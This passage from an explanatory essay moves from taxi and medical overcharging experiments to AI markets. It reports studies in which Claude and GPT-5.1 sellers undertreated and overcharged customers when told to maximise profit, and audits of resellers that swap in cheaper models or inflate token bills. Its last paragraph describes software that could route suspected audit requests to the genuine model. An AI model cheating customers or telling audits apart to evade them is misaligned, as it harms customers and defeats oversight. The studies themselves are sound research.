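A seller may charge an insured customer more without cheating. A doctor, for instance, might prescribe a better drug because the patient can now afford it. Lu (2014), whose experiment Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, separated this motive from the doctor's own profit by varying whether the patient was insured and where the patient would buy the drugs. Doctors who expected a share of the spending wrote prescriptions 43 per cent more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who expected no share did not respond to insurance, which is hard to explain if the higher spending was for the patient's benefit.

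Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter looked for the same reaction in Athens taxis. Two women and two men took each route within minutes of one another, and all told the driver in Greek that they were not from Athens. All four asked for a receipt, but one woman and one man added that their employer would reimburse them. The researchers again used GPS to calculate the correct fare, and counted a bill as overcharging if the excess was at least 5 per cent of the price.

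The final study covered 400 rides. Balafoutas reports in *Taking uninformed consumers for a ride* (LSE Business Review, 2017) that drivers overcharged 37 per cent of the passengers who mentioned an employer and 20 per cent of the others. Mentioning an employer raised the average price by 6.7 per cent but did not lead to longer detours, probably because a driver can falsify a bill without using extra fuel or time, while a detour wastes the passenger's time even if the employer pays the fare. Women paid 2.6 per cent more than men for the same ride.

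Even when passengers did not mention an employer, drivers overcharged far more often than in the first Athens study, where they overcharged Greeks from out of town on around 5 per cent of rides. Passengers in the two studies used the same script apart from the request for a receipt. However, the rides took place in different years, and the studies may have treated small discrepancies differently. Comparisons between passengers within either study are therefore more reliable than an estimate of how common taxi fraud is in Athens.

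Undercover customers follow a script, so these experiments measure only how sellers behave. Huck and colleagues studied both sellers and customers in a laboratory game with 224 participants, in which insurance spread the cost of needless treatment over all the patients in a session. Insured patients went to the doctor more often, and doctors overtreated them more often. Competition between doctors reduced overtreatment but only partly offset the effects of insurance.

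## AI systems as sellers and customers

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give medical, legal and financial advice that customers often cannot judge. Researchers have tested whether these systems cheat by placing them in the laboratory market of Dulleck and colleagues. Others have audited companies that sell access to the models. Customers of these companies may not be able to tell which model answered or whether the bill is right.

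### An AI seller with human customers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the seller. The costs, values and odds were the same as in the 2011 experiment, and four sellers competed for four customers. But each group played only one round under each rule, and a seller without customers earned nothing instead of 1.6 points. The model's prompt contained the rules and an instruction to maximise the seller's payoff. For comparison, all-human markets had about 300 people playing the seller and about 300 playing the customer.

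The lower outside option changes the prediction for a market with neither liability nor verifiability. A seller that always provides the small service at a price of 3 earns 1 point, which is now more than it would earn by staying out. Theory therefore predicts that customers will trade and that sellers will undertreat everyone with a major problem.

With neither liability nor verifiability, the AI always provided the small service and charged the high price. Under liability it provided the right service but still always charged the high price. Under verifiability it always provided the small service, even in a version where it had posted the equal-markup prices of 4 and 8, at which sellers should in theory be honest. Human sellers cheated much less. Between 15 and 20 per cent overcharged, and about 30 per cent planned to cheat at least one of their four possible customers.

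Erlei tested the AI with the instructions alone, with data from 300 simulated AI markets, and with data from 300 human decisions. The ranges in the table cover these three versions.

| Rule in force | Customers who bought, human sellers | Customers who bought, AI sellers | Efficiency, human sellers | Efficiency, AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66% | 44–50% | 0.61 | 0.37–0.38 |
| Verifiability | 66% | 67% at most | 0.65 | 0.39–0.43 |
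| Liability | 78% | 77–78% | 0.84 | 0.83–0.84 |

Efficiency here is a group's total income divided by the highest income it could have earned. A market without trade still has an efficiency of about 0.27, because four customers who stay out keep a total of 6.4 of the possible 24 points. In the 2011 experiment, such a market has an efficiency of zero, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

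With neither rule, customers were less willing to buy from an AI, but most of the efficiency gap came from undertreatment. When a seller always provides the small service, an average trade is worth 3 points to the two sides together, compared with 1.6 if the customer stays out. Even if 66 per cent of customers had bought from the AI, efficiency would have been only about 0.42.

The AI still earned more than human sellers did, at the customers' expense, which gives sellers a reason to use it. Under liability, it also usually took a larger share of the gains by charging 8 points. The version with data from AI markets charged only 6 points and left customers better off than human sellers did.

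### Letting sellers choose the AI's objective

In a further experiment, human sellers could hand their pricing and service decisions to the AI. Each seller made this choice under two conditions. In one, the AI always maximised the seller's profit. In the other, the seller could set the AI's objective to the seller's profit, the total gain or fairness alone, or could leave it blank. Customers always saw whether a seller was using the AI, but only some saw the AI's objective.

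Most sellers used the AI, and more did so when they could choose its objective. They most often chose their own profit or total gain, and about 20 per cent chose fairness. The table shows the results when there was neither liability nor verifiability.

| AI's objective | Shown to customers | Efficiency | Average customer income | Average seller income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller chooses | Yes | 0.74 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
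| Seller chooses | No | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always own profit | Yes | 0.52 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always own profit | No | 0.51 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Where sellers could choose, showing the AI's objective cut the share of customers who picked a profit-maximising AI from 53 to 11 per cent and raised the share who picked one that maximised the total gain from 20 to 58 per cent.

Showing customers the AI's objective worked because the objective shown was true. Sellers earned most when a profit-maximising AI kept its objective hidden, so a real seller would be tempted to advertise a generous objective while using a profit-maximising one. Erlei expects customers to disregard such claims unless regulation backs them. The sellers also did not know that customers might see their choice, so the experiment does not show which objective they would have chosen to attract customers.

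### AI on both sides of the market

When Erlei also used Claude for the customers, none bought without liability and all bought with it. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1, a later model from OpenAI. They ran 600 one-round markets, 50 for each combination of three rules (verifiability, liability or neither) and four objectives (own profit, fairness, total gain or none).

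As before, every customer entered the market under liability. With neither rule, customers bought only from sellers told to maximise the total gain, whose average prices were 2 and 6. Sellers with no stated objective cheated as consistently as those told to maximise their own profit.

Under verifiability, the AI customers did not react to markups as theory predicts. Sellers without an objective posted average prices of 4 and 7, and every customer bought. At those prices the seller earns 2 points on the small service and 1 on the large one, so a customer should expect undertreatment and an average gain of only 1 point, less than the outside option. Profit-maximising sellers posted equal-markup prices of 5 and 9, and nobody bought. Customers would have gained 3 points on average from an honest seller at those prices, but these sellers planned to undertreat them anyway.

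Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets for each condition, each lasting 16 rounds, without liability. Sellers soon lowered their prices and most customers started buying, but sellers with no objective or a selfish one kept undertreating almost everyone with a major problem. Customers looked for low prices and ignored the markups, so a cheap seller could cheat and still keep them.

In some of these markets, customers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before. In markets with neither rule, this form of reputation lowered total income from 15.2 to 9.8 points per round when sellers maximised their own profit, and raised it from 14.6 to 20.2 when sellers had no stated objective. Erlei and Meub conclude that reputation has unpredictable effects among AI systems.

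However, the mix of minor and major problems can explain the fall in income. The profit-maximising sellers undertreated every customer with a major problem, with or without reputation. Each trade was therefore worth 8 points if the problem was minor and −2 if it was major, whatever the price. The reported incomes imply that about 69 per cent of trades involved a minor problem without reputation, but only 47 per cent with it, although the odds were supposed to be even. With even odds, total income would have been about 10.1 without reputation and 10.8 with it. For sellers with no objective, the same calculation gives 10.7 and 12.7, so reputation would have raised income slightly in both cases. A similar imbalance affects the finding that verifiability lowered income for sellers with no objective.

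Erlei and Meub also compare their markets with the human ones from 2011. The table covers markets with competition but without liability, verifiability or reputation.

| Sellers | Customers who bought | Customers per active seller | Price paid | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 1.5 | 5.35 | 73% | 79% |
| AI, no objective | 77% | 3.0 | 4.66 | 100% | 62% |
| AI, own profit | 67% | 3.2 | 3.95 | 100% | 99% |
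| AI, fairness | 100% | 3.9 | 4.37 | 2% | 4% |
| AI, total gain | 100% | 3.5 | 3.43 | 6% | 7% |

AI customers mostly chose the same seller, prices were lower, and sellers cheated either nearly always or hardly ever. The AI sellers told to maximise the total gain lost an average of 0.8 points per round, which no real business could sustain. The paper also reports higher efficiency for most of the AI markets, but that comparison is unreliable because the paper subtracts both sides' outside options from the human figures and only the customers' from the AI figures.

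A single sentence in the instructions cut undertreatment from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. The experiments therefore show how two particular models carried out an objective, and are weak evidence of how AI sellers behave in general. Newer models have superseded both, and a company's instructions would differ from Erlei's.

### Audits of paid AI services

Many customers reach AI models through resellers, which pass each request to a model and return the answer. Resellers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word. A reseller can save money by using a cheaper model than the customer ordered. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family and a "quantized" copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power.

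A reseller that bills for an expensive AI model but runs a cheaper one is overcharging if the cheaper model does the job. If the cheaper model fails, the reseller has also undertreated the customer. This is closer to selling organic food than to car repair, because the customer has already decided what to order, while a car owner relies on the mechanic to diagnose the problem.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at each of three unofficial resellers by comparing the style of the answers with that of answers from known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, for example, requests for OpenAI's GPT-5 produced answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. In a trial with known models, the test wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest services and missed 5 per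 cent of substitutions.

Saving money cannot explain all the mismatches, because four of the 11 pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. The test also missed some bad service. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service but only about 37 per cent through the resellers, even though the test identified the right model at all three. Zhang and colleagues stress that a mismatch does not show what the reseller intended.

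In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten commercial resellers and also found undisclosed substitutions, as well as charges that differed from the announced prices. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, put the largest difference at 62.8 per cent. Charging more than the announced price for the service provided comes closest to overcharging.

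Some differences between services are innocent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and flagged 14 because of differences in quantization and low-level software. Quantization may still shortchange a customer who was promised the full version, but a difference in software need not.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a service by repeatedly asking it to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colors, then comparing its picks with those of the official model. An audit of 250 requests costs less than 5 US cents. But changes in a service's settings can also cause a mismatch, and the test cannot identify the cause. A reseller may also use the cheaper model for only some requests, which no single answer can reveal (*API-TAIL*, 2026).

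Bills can be wrong even when the provider runs the model the customer chose. Some models write long reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for these tokens while showing the customer at most a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example with 2,624 hidden tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to exploit this. A provider can report tokens that the model never produced, which is overcharging, or pad the reasoning with useless text, which is overtreatment. The paper does not measure how often providers do either.

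Providers can overcharge even for text the customer sees, because the same sentence can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider charging by the token can earn more by reporting a split with more tokens, and proposes charging by the character instead. Customers can count characters themselves, but a provider could still make answers longer than necessary.

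Chen and colleagues looked for such lengthening, a form of overtreatment, at 15 services. They sent each service 20 questions twice, once as written and once with an addition designed to produce a longer answer. If a provider is already lengthening its answers, the addition should make little difference. The test flagged seven services, but six of them only just reached the threshold. It flagged none of the four services advertising the older GPT-4o mini and seven of the 11 advertising other models, so some newer models may respond less to the addition. That cannot be the whole explanation, since two services advertising the same model scored 3 and 0. Chen and colleagues say their results do not prove that any provider deliberately lengthened its answers.

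### Which human findings apply to AI services

None of these audits changed the rules of the market, so applying the older findings to real AI services requires inference. Liability has the strongest support, since it worked with students, car mechanics and both AI models. But in all those experiments, software made failure impossible. A real liability rule works only if the customer can observe and prove a failure. That is feasible for a program that must pass agreed tests. It is much harder for legal advice that nobody challenges in court, or for a claim that an AI system is safe, because a dangerous fault may stay hidden for years. Even a visible failure may be due to the customer's own instructions.

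Usage logs, which list the model and the number of tokens, resemble verifiability, but they can rule out overcharging only if someone other than the seller can check them. A log that the provider writes itself is no better as evidence than the worn part a mechanic shows a customer, which may have come from someone else's car. Even an accurate log does not show whether the customer needed the larger model or the longer answer. In the human experiments without competition, verifiability was perfect but did little to improve efficiency, so accurate logs alone are unlikely to keep providers honest.

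How a provider charges should affect which kind of cheating to expect. If each extra token earns a profit, the provider gains from overtreatment, like a taxi driver who takes a detour. Under a flat monthly fee, extra work only adds to the provider's costs, so the provider is tempted to undertreat by using a cheaper model.

An employer that pays for its staff's AI use resembles an insurer. Repair shops and Athens taxi drivers both charged more when they thought someone else was paying. AI providers could do the same if they can tell that the user is not paying and the employer does not check the bills. A business account may reveal that the user is not paying. However, a large employer may be better able to check the bills than a taxi passenger's employer, because it can compare thousands of requests and run cheap audits.

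Those audits work best if the provider cannot recognize them. The Athens drivers did not know their passengers were researchers, but a reseller's software can inspect every request. Miao and colleagues warn that the software could send suspected tests to the right model and other requests to a cheaper one.
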